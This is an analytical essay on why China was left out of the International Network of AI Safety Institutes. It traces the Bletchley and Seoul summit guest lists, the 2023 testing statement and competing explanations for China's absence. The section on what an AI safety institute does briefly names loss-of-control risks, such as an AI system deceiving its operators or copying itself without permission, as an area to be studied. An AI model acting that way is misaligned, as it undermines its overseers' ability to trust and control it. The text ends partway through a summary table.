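# Why China was left out of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024

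## The network, its founding members and what China had signed

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a group of government-backed technical bodies that study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and compare ways of testing for them. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. China was not a member, although a year earlier it and all ten founding members had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of advanced AI.

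TIME, reporting from the San Francisco meeting, called China's absence "notable". It added that on the opening day the Chinese company DeepSeek had announced a model thought to be the first to rival o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI. No government has published a reason for leaving China out, or for China staying out if that was its choice.

The group was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which reports on a July 2026 meeting, lists the same ten members.

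### What an AI safety institute does

In 2023 most testing of the most advanced AI systems took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. AI safety institutes are meant to let governments check for themselves. They are government-backed technical bodies that test advanced AI systems, research their risks or issue guidance on them.

The British one came first. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced it on 26 October 2023, according to a letter to the House of Lords from the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. A week later the UK government set out its functions in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023): to evaluate advanced systems, to do basic safety research, and to pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. An evaluation, in this sense, is a systematic assessment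 of what a system can do and how well its safeguards hold. The institute planned to begin with four areas:

- capabilities that a malicious user could exploit, for instance in hacking, biology or chemistry
- harms to society, such as bias and manipulation
- the strength of a system's safeguards against deliberate attack
- loss of control, such as a system that deceives its operators or copies itself without permission

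The government wrote that the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as "safe" and would bear no responsibility for decisions to release one. The institute also depended on companies to give its staff access. But the government argued that only governments could run evaluations bearing on national security, because these need very sensitive knowledge. It promised to share results with other countries only where it could do so safely. So an institute does some work that any foreign scientist could read and some that its government would probably show only to close allies.

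The American institute followed on 1 November 2023, when the U.S. Department of Commerce announced it in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It was to help develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide environments for researchers to test models. Half a year before the plan for a network, the department also said that the institute would work with its counterparts in "ally and partner nations".

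Other governments copied the model loosely. Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed the prospective members in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). It found that typical budgets were about $10 million a year and that the more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff. Britain's budget was far larger, at roughly £50 million a year. Some institutes were part of ministries or standards agencies, while South Korea's was in a government-funded research organisation and Singapore's was in a university centre. The EU sent its AI Office, the only one of these bodies with regulatory powers. Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would set up an institute.

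### What China agreed to at Bletchley

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration (UK government, 2023).

The declaration China signed committed it and the other signatories to fairly little. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the signatories accepted that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop domestic policies to address them, while recognising that national approaches might differ. They also said that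 companies developing unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. The declaration does not oblige a signatory to found an institute, open its companies' models to foreign testers or admit any other signatory to a later group.

In the one sentence that bears directly on the network, the signatories resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". "Frontier AI" means models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The sentence can easily be read as a promise that China would have a place in whatever came next, and a network with no Chinese member does not fit well with the word "inclusive".

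However, the wording of the promise is weaker than it looks. The signatories were referring to a network of research and did not mention government institutes. The same sentence lists "plurilateral" collaboration, meaning work among a limited group of states, as part of the wider network, so a small club of institutes is compatible with the promise.

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a report on the state of the science of AI safety, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel of representatives from the countries attending. In its paper on the new institute, the UK government described this as part of the countries' continued cooperation "as an informal network". China qualified for the panel because it had attended. A British official could therefore have argued in 2024 that this work fulfilled the Bletchley promise of an inclusive network.

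### From Bletchley to San Francisco

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China and 27 other countries, with the EU, agree the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November. Ten countries and the EU, without China, agree a separate statement on safety testing on 2 November. |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May ten countries and the EU issue the Seoul Statement of Intent, which announces the plan for a network. |
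| 18 September 2024 | The US Commerce and State Departments announce the date and place of the network's first meeting. |
| 20–21 November 2024 | The network meets for the first time, in San Francisco. |

In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners", but did not define "key partners". Their plans included sharing information about models, monitoring AI incidents and building evaluations together. The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) presented the network as a way to bring together the publicly backed bodies created since the Bletchley summit.

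NIST's release on the *Inaugural Convening of International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the correct dates for the San Francisco meeting, which the American hosts opened on 20 November. CSIS, writing beforehand, gave the dates as 21 and 22 November.

The network's founding members differed slightly from the signatories of the Seoul Statement of Intent. Germany and Italy had signed it but took part in San Francisco only through the EU, while Kenya became a member without having signed.

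Many other Bletchley countries were also left out of the network. Of the 28, nine became members and five more (Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain) had a seat only through the EU. The other fourteen, including India, Brazil, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, had no representation. China's absence alone is therefore weak evidence that anybody singled it out. China does differ from the others in its weight in the field. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy named China as the most notable non-member near the frontier of AI development.

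### What membership brought in 2024

Members took part in some early and rather modest joint work. Their shared purpose is set out in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), dated 21 November, which covers research, testing, guidance (mainly shared ways of interpreting test results) and inclusion. It describes what members "plan" and "intend" to do, and the paragraph on each area contains "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Under inclusion, members planned to engage countries "in all regions of the world". Read literally, that includes China, but members could engage with a country without admitting it to the network.

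The network's most concrete product was a trial run of joint testing. In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released model from the American company Meta. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that their scores on the same set of grade-school maths problems at first differed by more than five percentage points. The teams compared code and traced the gap to how their software extracted the model's answers and how long it let them be. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

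On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, scores ranged from 73.3 for Britain to 82.7 for the United States. The teams had deliberately written different instructions to the model on this test to see how much the differences mattered. The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

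These lessons are about measurement, and the institutes said they were not seeking new findings on safety. They used a public model and public tests, so a Chinese participant would have learned no secrets from the exercise. Fear of leaks therefore cannot explain much about China's exclusion from the network as it stood in November 2024. It could explain more about China's exclusion from the network the founders hoped to build, since the Seoul signatories had listed sharing information about models' capabilities and risks as a possible next step.

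In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), the members also agreed that a risk assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder (drawing on people from industry, academia and civil society as well as government), iterative and reproducible. Each member remained free to run and adapt its own assessments.

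There was also more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, meaning AI-generated images, sound and text of the kind used for fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse. The breakdown is in NIST's fact sheet on the *International Network of AI Safety Institutes at Inaugural Convening* (2024).

| Source | Pledge (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| United States, through its foreign aid agency | 3.8 million |
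| Australia | 1.42 million a year |
| South Korea | 1.8 million a year for four years |
| Knight Foundation | 3 million |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropies | 1 million |
| Omidyar Network | 250,000 |

The pledges total about $11.3 million, counting only one year of funding from Australia and South Korea. Only three of the ten members pledged money, and members had no common fund to draw on. The American pledge was for AI work in developing countries more broadly, including work on synthetic content.

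So a government outside the network missed little of practical value in 2024, though it had no say in methods that might later become international practice. It may still have attended the meeting, since the hosts also expected scientists from governments outside the network.

### What the founders left unwritten

The network had no treaty, and its founding texts are statements of intent that create no legal duties. It also had no secretariat. According to Adan and colleagues, the British and American institutes did the organising, with help from other parts of their governments. The United States was the first chair, but just before the meeting NIST still listed governance and structure among the topics members had yet to discuss.

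The network also had no voting rules. CSIS observed that the Seoul text did not address voting, and that members had equal standing and decided by consensus or by opting in. If that is right, a single member could presumably have blocked a newcomer, and there would be no record of a formal vote.

The most important gap for China is the lack of published admission criteria. Adan and colleagues found no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible, and thought the network "better conceptualized as a gathering of various different entities" than as an entity itself. CSIS left open whether the network would stay closed or admit any country that wished to join, and suggested requiring applicants to show they could contribute expertise. *Safer together*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, listed managing admissions among the tasks for a future secretariat.

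Without a membership rule, no one can show that China failed to qualify. The closest thing to a requirement is in the September announcement, where NIST wrote that experts would come from each member's safety institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office". This describes who would represent a member but doesn't explain how a country became one.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of an international AI body that China has proposed, classes the network's membership as "values-gated", meaning that states join because they already share certain political commitments. This fits the list of members reasonably well and may be correct, but it is a scholar's inference from that list, and the founders never published such a condition.

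## Three explanations for China's absence

On 6 February 2025, eleven weeks after the San Francisco meeting, Caroline Meinhardt and Graham Webster wrote that the back story to China's absence "remains unclear". Their article, *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), was published by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. They reported that observers had "privately speculated" about three explanations. Bureaucratic friction, or the lack of any precedent for such a body, may have kept China from founding an institute quickly. The organisers may have wanted to exclude China and work with "like-minded" partners, meaning governments that share their political values. Or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then getting no invitation.

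Two of these guesses concern China's own hesitation and one concerns deliberate exclusion. It may also be that nobody made a decision about China at all. DigiChina came close to this explanation in its own cautious judgement that the lack of a Chinese institute had "at least in part" kept China out.

### Deliberate exclusion

On this account, the organisers wanted like-minded countries to agree on how governments test advanced AI before China could influence the decision. The reasoning is that a small group's technical practices can gradually become rules for everyone else.

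Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, CSIS saw the network as a chance to extend American leadership and to influence rules that American companies would have to follow. The EU's AI Office had until May 2025 to draw up codes of practice for the developers of the most advanced models, almost all of them American companies, and it might borrow from the network's work. CSIS did not argue for keeping China out, but an official who accepted its reasoning would have had little reason to offer a rival a seat, especially in a group that worked by consensus.

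Another possible explanation is that like-minded alliances can cooperate most deeply on AI, while broader groups have less common ground. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings Institution commentary. They thought the G7, a club of seven rich democracies, had been more agile for the same reason. Their argument was about small groups in general, and they did not claim that the network's organisers had reasoned this way.

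Secrecy is a weaker motive for excluding China than it first appears. Adan and colleagues suggested that institutes might share methods for national-security tests only with countries that already share intelligence with them. That rule would also exclude some founding members, so the organisers could have kept secrets within a smaller group of members and still admitted China to the wider network.

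Few people have said outright that the organisers excluded China on purpose. Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, came close in a recorded message to the San Francisco meeting. TIME reported that he stressed that the Chinese Communist Party must not get to "write the rules of the road". But Schumer spoke for himself, and the Commerce and State Departments ran the meeting.

A Chinese version of this explanation appeared before the meeting in *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024), a preview from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which is led by Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. The preview warned that Western countries might build a strongly exclusive technical network to stay dominant in core technologies. Technology would move freely within a "core circle", while countries in an "outer circle" would face stricter checks. This was a forecast,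 and CISS did not report that anyone had turned China away. The preview also expected agreements with some binding force, but the members produced none.

American analysts writing at the same time treated the matter as unsettled. Adan and colleagues wrote that the United States and its allies "might be reluctant" to include the Chinese government. LaRivee (2024) wrote in *AI safety concerns transcend borders*, an Atlantic Council article published five days before the meeting, that whether to invite a Chinese delegation was perhaps the most pressing question for the network's future. He thought that including China in policy work might be "a bridge too far for some members". If the organisers had already decided to exclude China, these analysts either did not know or did not say so.

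### Default

The default explanation does not require a motive for excluding China. The hosts included most of the Seoul signatories from May in the San Francisco meeting in November, and China was absent because it had not signed in Seoul.

Nobody seems to have argued for this explanation at length. Adan and colleagues come nearest, remarking that the confirmed attendees closely overlapped with the Seoul signatories. The network had no admission procedure, so officials may never have had to consider China and write down a reason for leaving it out. The founding members also presented the network as a continuation, describing themselves in its mission statement as "affirming and building on" the Seoul text.

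But the membership list changed after Seoul, with Kenya added and Germany and Italy dropped as separate members. Somebody therefore reviewed the list, and had at least an occasion to consider which other countries were missing.

Another version of the default explanation is that China had no AI safety institute. A network of these institutes naturally draws on countries that have one, so the hosts had no obvious Chinese body to contact. DigiChina's own judgement fits this version.

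But "having an institute" was a loose condition. In the mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes called themselves "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", a broader description than the network's name. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, says the European Commission gave its AI Office the duties of a safety institute only when governments announced the network. The brief also leaves five Seoul signatories out of its analysis because they had announced so little about their plans.

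So a government could qualify by pointing to an office it already had, and China had candidates. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, published in October 2024 by IAPS, where Adan and colleagues work, identified five Chinese institutions doing comparable work, including the government-backed Shanghai AI Lab and a committee of the national standards body. It is therefore hard to argue that China had nobody to send. It is less clear who should have made the first move. The hosts could have approached one of these bodies, or Beijing could have put one forward.

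### China's own hesitation

*Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, by Elmgren and Guest, gave the fullest statement of this explanation in the week of the San Francisco meeting. It described several obstacles inside China. Beijing and Shanghai had each set up a local body that was seeking promotion to the national level. Elmgren and Guest thought that similar manoeuvring might be going on within the party and the state over the location, staff and goals of a national institute. Existing institutes differed so much that the rivals had no standard model to settle the argument. China also hoped to lead on AI governance, so it would not want to be seen copying Britain and America. And it might found an institute on a Western model "only to be passed over for an invite to the party".

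Seven months later, the same two researchers and a colleague published *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which had much more evidence. It drew on dozens of interviews and described competing bids, rumours and months without an official announcement. China presented its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025. CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, and Singer and colleagues observed that this form spared the government from choosing among the competing bids. That fits the explanation that rivalry caused the delay, but it is not strong evidence, because Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing bodies.

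A more principled reason for hesitation is China's preference for the United Nations, where, as Kerry and colleagues put it, member states decide. Two Chinese academics, Li and Li (2024), took this line two weeks before the San Francisco meeting in *Can't leave China out of AI*, an opinion article in China Daily. They explained China's absence as a wish to keep its distance from "Global West-centric efforts to set global norms". But they also insisted that China "must not be excluded" from setting those norms, which is an odd demand if the absence was purely China's choice. Elmgren and Guest doubted that the preference for the UN was decisive, noting that Beijing often called for the UN to take the lead but kept sending delegations to the Western-led summits.

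Even if all of this is right, it directly explains only why China had no institute. It explains China's absence from the network only if the organisers would have let China in once it had founded one. Elmgren and Guest did not assume this. They wrote that China had not been invited to San Francisco, while two countries without institutes had, and that a Chinese institute would not guarantee anyone's willingness to cooperate.

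The fear of refusal also connects this explanation to the first one. If Beijing held back because it expected Washington to block it, and Washington would have done so, then both explanations are correct, and China's hesitation was partly a result of American exclusion.

### Four meanings of "deliberate"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "deliberate", which can mean at least four things here:

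- Refusing a request: China asks to join and the members say no.
- Deciding not to invite: the organisers consider China and choose to leave it out.
- Choosing a criterion that China could not meet: the organisers admit only countries with an institute, for example, knowing that China has none.
- Keeping an old list knowing whom it omits: the organisers reuse the Seoul signatories, notice that China is not among them and carry on.

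A refusal would be the easiest explanation to recognise, but China would first have had to ask to join. DigiChina, Elmgren and Guest, and Singer and colleagues all discussed China's absence, and none of them mentioned such a request. Officials in a few Washington and London offices could have decided among themselves not to invite China, so outsiders would need a document or a participant's account to establish that they did.

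If a membership criterion kept China out, the organisers' motive matters. They might have wanted members with technical staff and merely foreseen that the rule would exclude China, or they might have chosen the rule because it would. Their choice of rule is a clue to their motive, since China would probably have passed if they had adopted CSIS's suggestion and asked applicants to show relevant expertise.

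The same absence can be both deliberate and a default. For example, Anna takes over a monthly dinner from a colleague, notices that Ben is not on the guest list, and sends the invitations without adding him. Ben never asked to come, and Anna never considered whether to invite him, so his absence is a default by the first two meanings. By the last meaning it is deliberate, because Anna knew the list omitted him and used it anyway. If the colleague had left Ben off out of dislike, Anna has also carried out a decision she didn't make.

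In September 2024, the American hosts may have been working from a list they inherited from Seoul, which earlier events had shaped. Two people could agree on everything the hosts did and still disagree about whether the hosts excluded China deliberately.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations on three points.

| | Deliberate exclusion | Default | China's hesitation |
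|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations in 2024 | The organisers discuss China and send its government no invitation, or refuse a request | The organisers send no invitation and do not discuss China | The organisers are open to China, and Beijing declines or shows no interest |
| Other countries without institutes | Friendly governments get in anyway | Under an inherited list, Seoul signatories get in and others do not; under an institute rule, no country without one gets in | If the missing institute was the obstacle, it also keeps other countries out |
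| After China has a counterpart body | Members still keep China out, or find a new condition | Members treat China like any other candidate | China asks to join, unless it prefers the UN or still fears a refusal |

China would have received no invitation whether the organisers excluded it deliberately or left it out by default, so the lack of one is little help in choosing between those explanations. Signs that the organisers had thought about China, such as an unusual arrangement for Chinese participants, would be more useful evidence. Adan and colleagues suggested two such arrangements. China could become an associate member, able to join working groups but not to vote, or the network could admit particular Chinese institutions and scientists as observers. LaRivee likewise thought that a narrow technical mandate might make room for Chinese experts. Organisers would probably do something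 like this if they wanted Chinese knowledge without Chinese influence over the rules, but not if they had never considered China.

Comparing China with other countries is the cleanest test because it does not depend on anyone's account of motives. If the hosts waived the need for an institute for some governments, China's lack of one cannot by itself explain its absence. The membership list could still have been carried over from Seoul, provided that the countries that received waivers had signed there. A member with neither an institute nor a Seoul signature would be the hardest to reconcile with either version of the explanation that China was left out by default.

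Events after February 2025 should in principle be the best test, because China had by then removed the most obvious obstacle by setting up CnAISDA, but other conditions had changed too. DigiChina thought that CnAISDA might open the way to membership but expected opposition to persist, especially after DeepSeek had released strong new models. A new American administration had taken office in January and put less weight on AI safety. By June, as Singer and colleagues noted, one of CnAISDA's member institutions was on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. If the network's members kept China out in 2025, they may therefore have had reasons that did not exist in 2024. Admitting China would be easier to interpret, because it would be strong evidence against the idea that the members had reserved the network for like-minded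 countries on principle.

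## How the Bletchley and Seoul guest lists shaped the founding group

In September 2024 the American hosts may have inherited a list of governments that began as the guest list for one British meeting. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak held that meeting on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, and Britain did not name China among those taking part. Ten countries and the EU agreed the testing statement there, and the same governments signed the Seoul Statement of Intent in May 2024. China's exclusion from the network may therefore stem largely from how British officials handled China in the autumn of 2023, a year before the network met in San Francisco.

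### Why Britain invited China

The British government initially described the summit as one for "like-minded countries", the Financial Times reported in September 2023. Some people outside government wanted a broader meeting. In *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, Garfinkel and Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI said the summit might be a "critical and fleeting opportunity" to bring China into global AI governance. Darren Jones, a Labour MP, proposed a club of the most advanced AI nations, modelled on the G7 but open to China. He considered agreement on such a club the least the summit should achieve, according to the technology news site UKTN (2023).

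The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed in September that Britain had invited China. In VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*, he argued that the government could not protect the British public from AI if it were to "exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech". A minister repeated this on 17 October in a written answer, published in UK Parliament's *China* (2023), to an MP who had asked how the invitation would affect national security. The answer said that risks such as the misuse of AI for biological or cyber-attacks called for a global approach. It also restated Britain's general policy of protecting its institutions, aligning with partners and engaging with China where that served the national interest.

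In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) defended inviting China, saying on 26 October that no AI strategy could be serious without "at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, went further, saying in City A.M.'s *UK minister* that having one Chinese method of ensuring safety and another for the rest of the world "would not be safe".

Most of these arguments support talking to China about dangers that cross borders, and a government could accept them and still exclude China from model testing. But if China and everyone else need a common method, as Berry argued, then it is a mistake to develop testing methods in a group without China. Berry probably didn't mean anything so specific, and the organisers did not take his reasoning that far.

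### Objections, and a partial invitation

Much of the criticism came from Sunak's own party, as Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) noted. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to him in the week before the summit, asking him to withdraw China's invitation. She told him that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at the summit, according to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported that critics compared the government's stance to appeasement.

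There was also a more practical worry about spying, after news emerged that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. On 16 September, Stacey and Milmo reported in *Sunak may ban China from half of AI summit amid spying concerns* (2023) that Sunak was considering keeping Chinese officials out of half the summit. A day later the state newspaper China Daily published *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), so people in Beijing knew that the invitation might be partial. Later that month Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told the Financial Times that Britain was still "working through" China's exact role.

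If Truss was right that China would break any agreement, Britain had no reason to seek its signature on the Bletchley Declaration, and Sunak plainly rejected that view. Britain could address the fear of spying, however, by inviting Chinese officials but keeping them out of some sessions. The eventual arrangement looks much more like a response to that fear, though it also gave Sunak an answer to his critics.

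The evidence that allied governments objected is thinner. Sumability's *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies*, an undated automated news summary, reports that Japan, the United States and the EU resisted China's involvement. It adds that Britain might limit China to policy discussions and keep it out of the central diplomatic events. That is close to what happened, but the summary names no official and does not report what any ally said.

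In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, Henshall (2023) described the United States as preferring to reserve advanced AI for its allies and to coordinate with them in small forums such as the G7. However, Henshall also reported that the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, shared a stage with China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, on the summit's first day. American officials were evidently willing to appear with China at the summit, but it is unknown whether they insisted on excluding it from the smaller founding group.

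Dowden came closest to an official explanation on 1 November, when he told Bloomberg TV that like-minded countries would be working together in some sessions, so "it might not be appropriate for China to join" (Reuters, *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not*, 2023). This is good evidence that a senior minister had considered China's participation and thought some sessions unsuitable for it. But Dowden did not explain why they were unsuitable, and he was talking about a two-day summit, before anyone had announced a network.

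### One track for everyone and one for a few

The organisers had planned the separation. The UK government's official programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), scheduled open discussions among all delegations for the first day. On the second, Sunak would convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts" while the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met her foreign counterparts.

The scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio belonged to the open track. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) names 29 represented countries, including China, as well as the EU. The report was to summarise existing research, without producing new material or recommending policies. Donelan's ministers discussed it on the second day and concluded that countries should nominate members for its advisory panel, according to the UK government's *AI Safety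 Summit 2023* (2023), a summary of that day's roundtables. This kind of cooperation was safe because a Chinese panel member could comment on published science without seeing anybody's unreleased model.

The testing statement covered more sensitive ground. As the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed with ten companies to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and France's Mistral AI, and none was Chinese. The tests were to cover risks to national security as well as to safety and society, and to take place both before and after a model's release. The governments also planned to:

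- build up their own capacity for testing
- exchange staff and collaborate on research
- develop shared methods and, "in due course", shared standards
- pass on results, where they could do so securely, to other countries where companies would deploy the model

Much of the network's later programme is already there, including joint work on methods like those the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried a year later.

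Sunak distinguished the two groups in his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). He said the "whole international community" had agreed to the scientific report, while the agreement on testing was between "like-minded governments and AI companies". The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) similarly records that all countries in attendance welcomed the report, while "a number of countries" agreed to the testing. Yet it also records many participants as agreeing that the risks of AI require governments to "look beyond traditional groupings".

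Seven of the ten countries on the testing statement make up the G7, whose meetings the EU also attends. The other three are Australia, South Korea and Singapore. Sunak presented the agreement as building on the G7's Hiroshima process, its 2023 work on principles for developers of advanced AI. The British may have started from the G7 and added three friendly governments with an interest in the subject. Habit may therefore partly explain China's absence, though Dowden's remark makes it hard to believe that it was the only reason.

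The invitations seem to have settled the membership before anyone agreed on a text. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023), a preview of the second day, listed the governments due at Sunak's first session as the United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany and Australia, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video. That covers every eventual member except Canada and Britain, the host. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong's Participation in the AI Safety Summit* (2023) also reports that Lee took part on 2 November at Sunak's invitation. There is no sign that Britain circulated the testing statement among all the delegations and that these ten volunteered.

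Technical strength does not explain the selection either. Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of Chinese technology, told TIME that China was one of the two major players in developing some frontier models, whereas several of the ten countries had no company among the developers present. In the testing statement, governments envisaged working with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". China clearly had the capabilities, so any doubt must have concerned its interests. But the phrase described partners for testing and was never an admission rule. The participants also intended to "expand their cooperation with further countries", particularly developing ones, which, taken at face value, left room for China later.

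### Wu Zhaohui's second day

China's science ministry said on 3 November that Wu had attended a top-level ministerial meeting the day before, the second day of the summit, Reuters reported. Britain had not listed China among the participants, and Wu was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. When Reuters asked why, the ministry referred the question to the British department responsible, and a British government spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries' participation.

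Both governments' accounts may be true. Sunak's small group and Donelan's ministers met at the same time, so Wu could have sat with Donelan's ministers while Sunak's group discussed testing. This would fit China's description of the meeting as ministerial and explain why China supported the scientific report but did not appear on the testing statement. It is an inference, because the British summary of the roundtables names only their chairs.

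Reuters mentioned other possible reasons for Wu's low profile, including his rank. As a vice minister, he was junior to the others in the senior meeting, who included the US vice president and the president of the European Commission. Protocol may well explain the photograph, but it is a less convincing explanation for the testing statement, since Wu's rank had not prevented China from agreeing to the Bletchley Declaration the day before.

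Another possibility is that China did not support the testing agreement. The Chinese ministry declined to tell Reuters why it had not agreed to it, but nobody has established that China was free to agree. The testing statement is evidence of China's own hesitation only if Britain offered China the text and China refused. At the closing news conference, a journalist asked Sunak why China had been excluded from the final day. Sunak replied that he had achieved the outcome he wanted, with China engaged in the process. He did not say that Beijing had refused, though that would have been an easy answer to give.

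### The same eleven names

The Statement of Intent of 21 May 2024 lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. These are exactly the governments on the testing statement. In the opening paragraph of the text published by South Korea's presidential office, the leaders acknowledge the testing statement by title and trace it to the Bletchley leaders' session.

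The group that announced the network already existed on 2 November 2023, when only Britain and the United States had announced institutes. The British organisers therefore cannot have chosen the group based on who had an institute, and China's lack of one did not keep it out at this stage.

A speaker at Bletchley said that each country should have something like an AI safety institute and that these bodies needed "an AI safety network". ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* identifies him as Yi, apparently the Chinese AI researcher Zeng Yi. If this was Zeng, a Chinese scientist publicly proposed something very like the network half a year before the Seoul signatories did. He could not commit his government, but at least one well-placed person in China would have liked the idea.

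The matching names are much weaker evidence of motive. They are equally consistent with a decision to reserve testing for political friends and with officials reusing a convenient list. Britain co-hosted both summits, so its staff had the first list to hand when they prepared the second. One faint hint in the Seoul text is that the leaders included "appropriate research security practices" among the possible areas of cooperation. This generally means preventing foreign governments and others from stealing or misusing research. Western officials often have China in mind when they talk about research security, but they also use the phrase in many documents that have little to do with China.

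The evidence that China was deliberately excluded from the leaders' session at Bletchley is fairly strong, and as far as anyone can tell the decision was British. Sunak reportedly considered a partial ban, Dowden said publicly that China might not belong in some sessions, and the British then described the senior meeting as a gathering of like-minded representatives. This is weaker evidence that anyone deliberately excluded China from the network, because British officials in November 2023 may not have known that their guest list would also shape the membership of an organisation that grew out of the meeting.

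### China at the Seoul summit

South Korea and Britain chose to follow the Bletchley invitation list at Seoul and invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired the leaders' session by video on 21 May. Its participants issued the Statement of Intent and the Seoul Declaration, a general statement on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. The ministers met in person the next day.

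China was absent when the leaders announced the network but attended the ministers' meeting a day later. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among the participants, as does *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT*, a report in the Korean newspaper The Asia Business Daily.

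Sources disagree about what China signed in Seoul. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* reports that Chinese representatives and companies signed "ministerial and business statements" at the ministers' session and a parallel forum. But the AI Seoul Summit's published *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists 27 countries and the EU, and China is not among them. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) gives the same count. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) and The Independent reported at the time that China took part in the talks but did not join the agreement.

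China did not sign the ministerial statement, as the published text should confirm. The foundation may have confused that statement with a business pledge that Chinese companies supported.

| Text | Date | Governments agreeing | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Agreed |
| Support for the scientific report | 2 November 2023 | 29 countries and the EU | Agreed |
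| Testing statement | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries and the EU | Not named |
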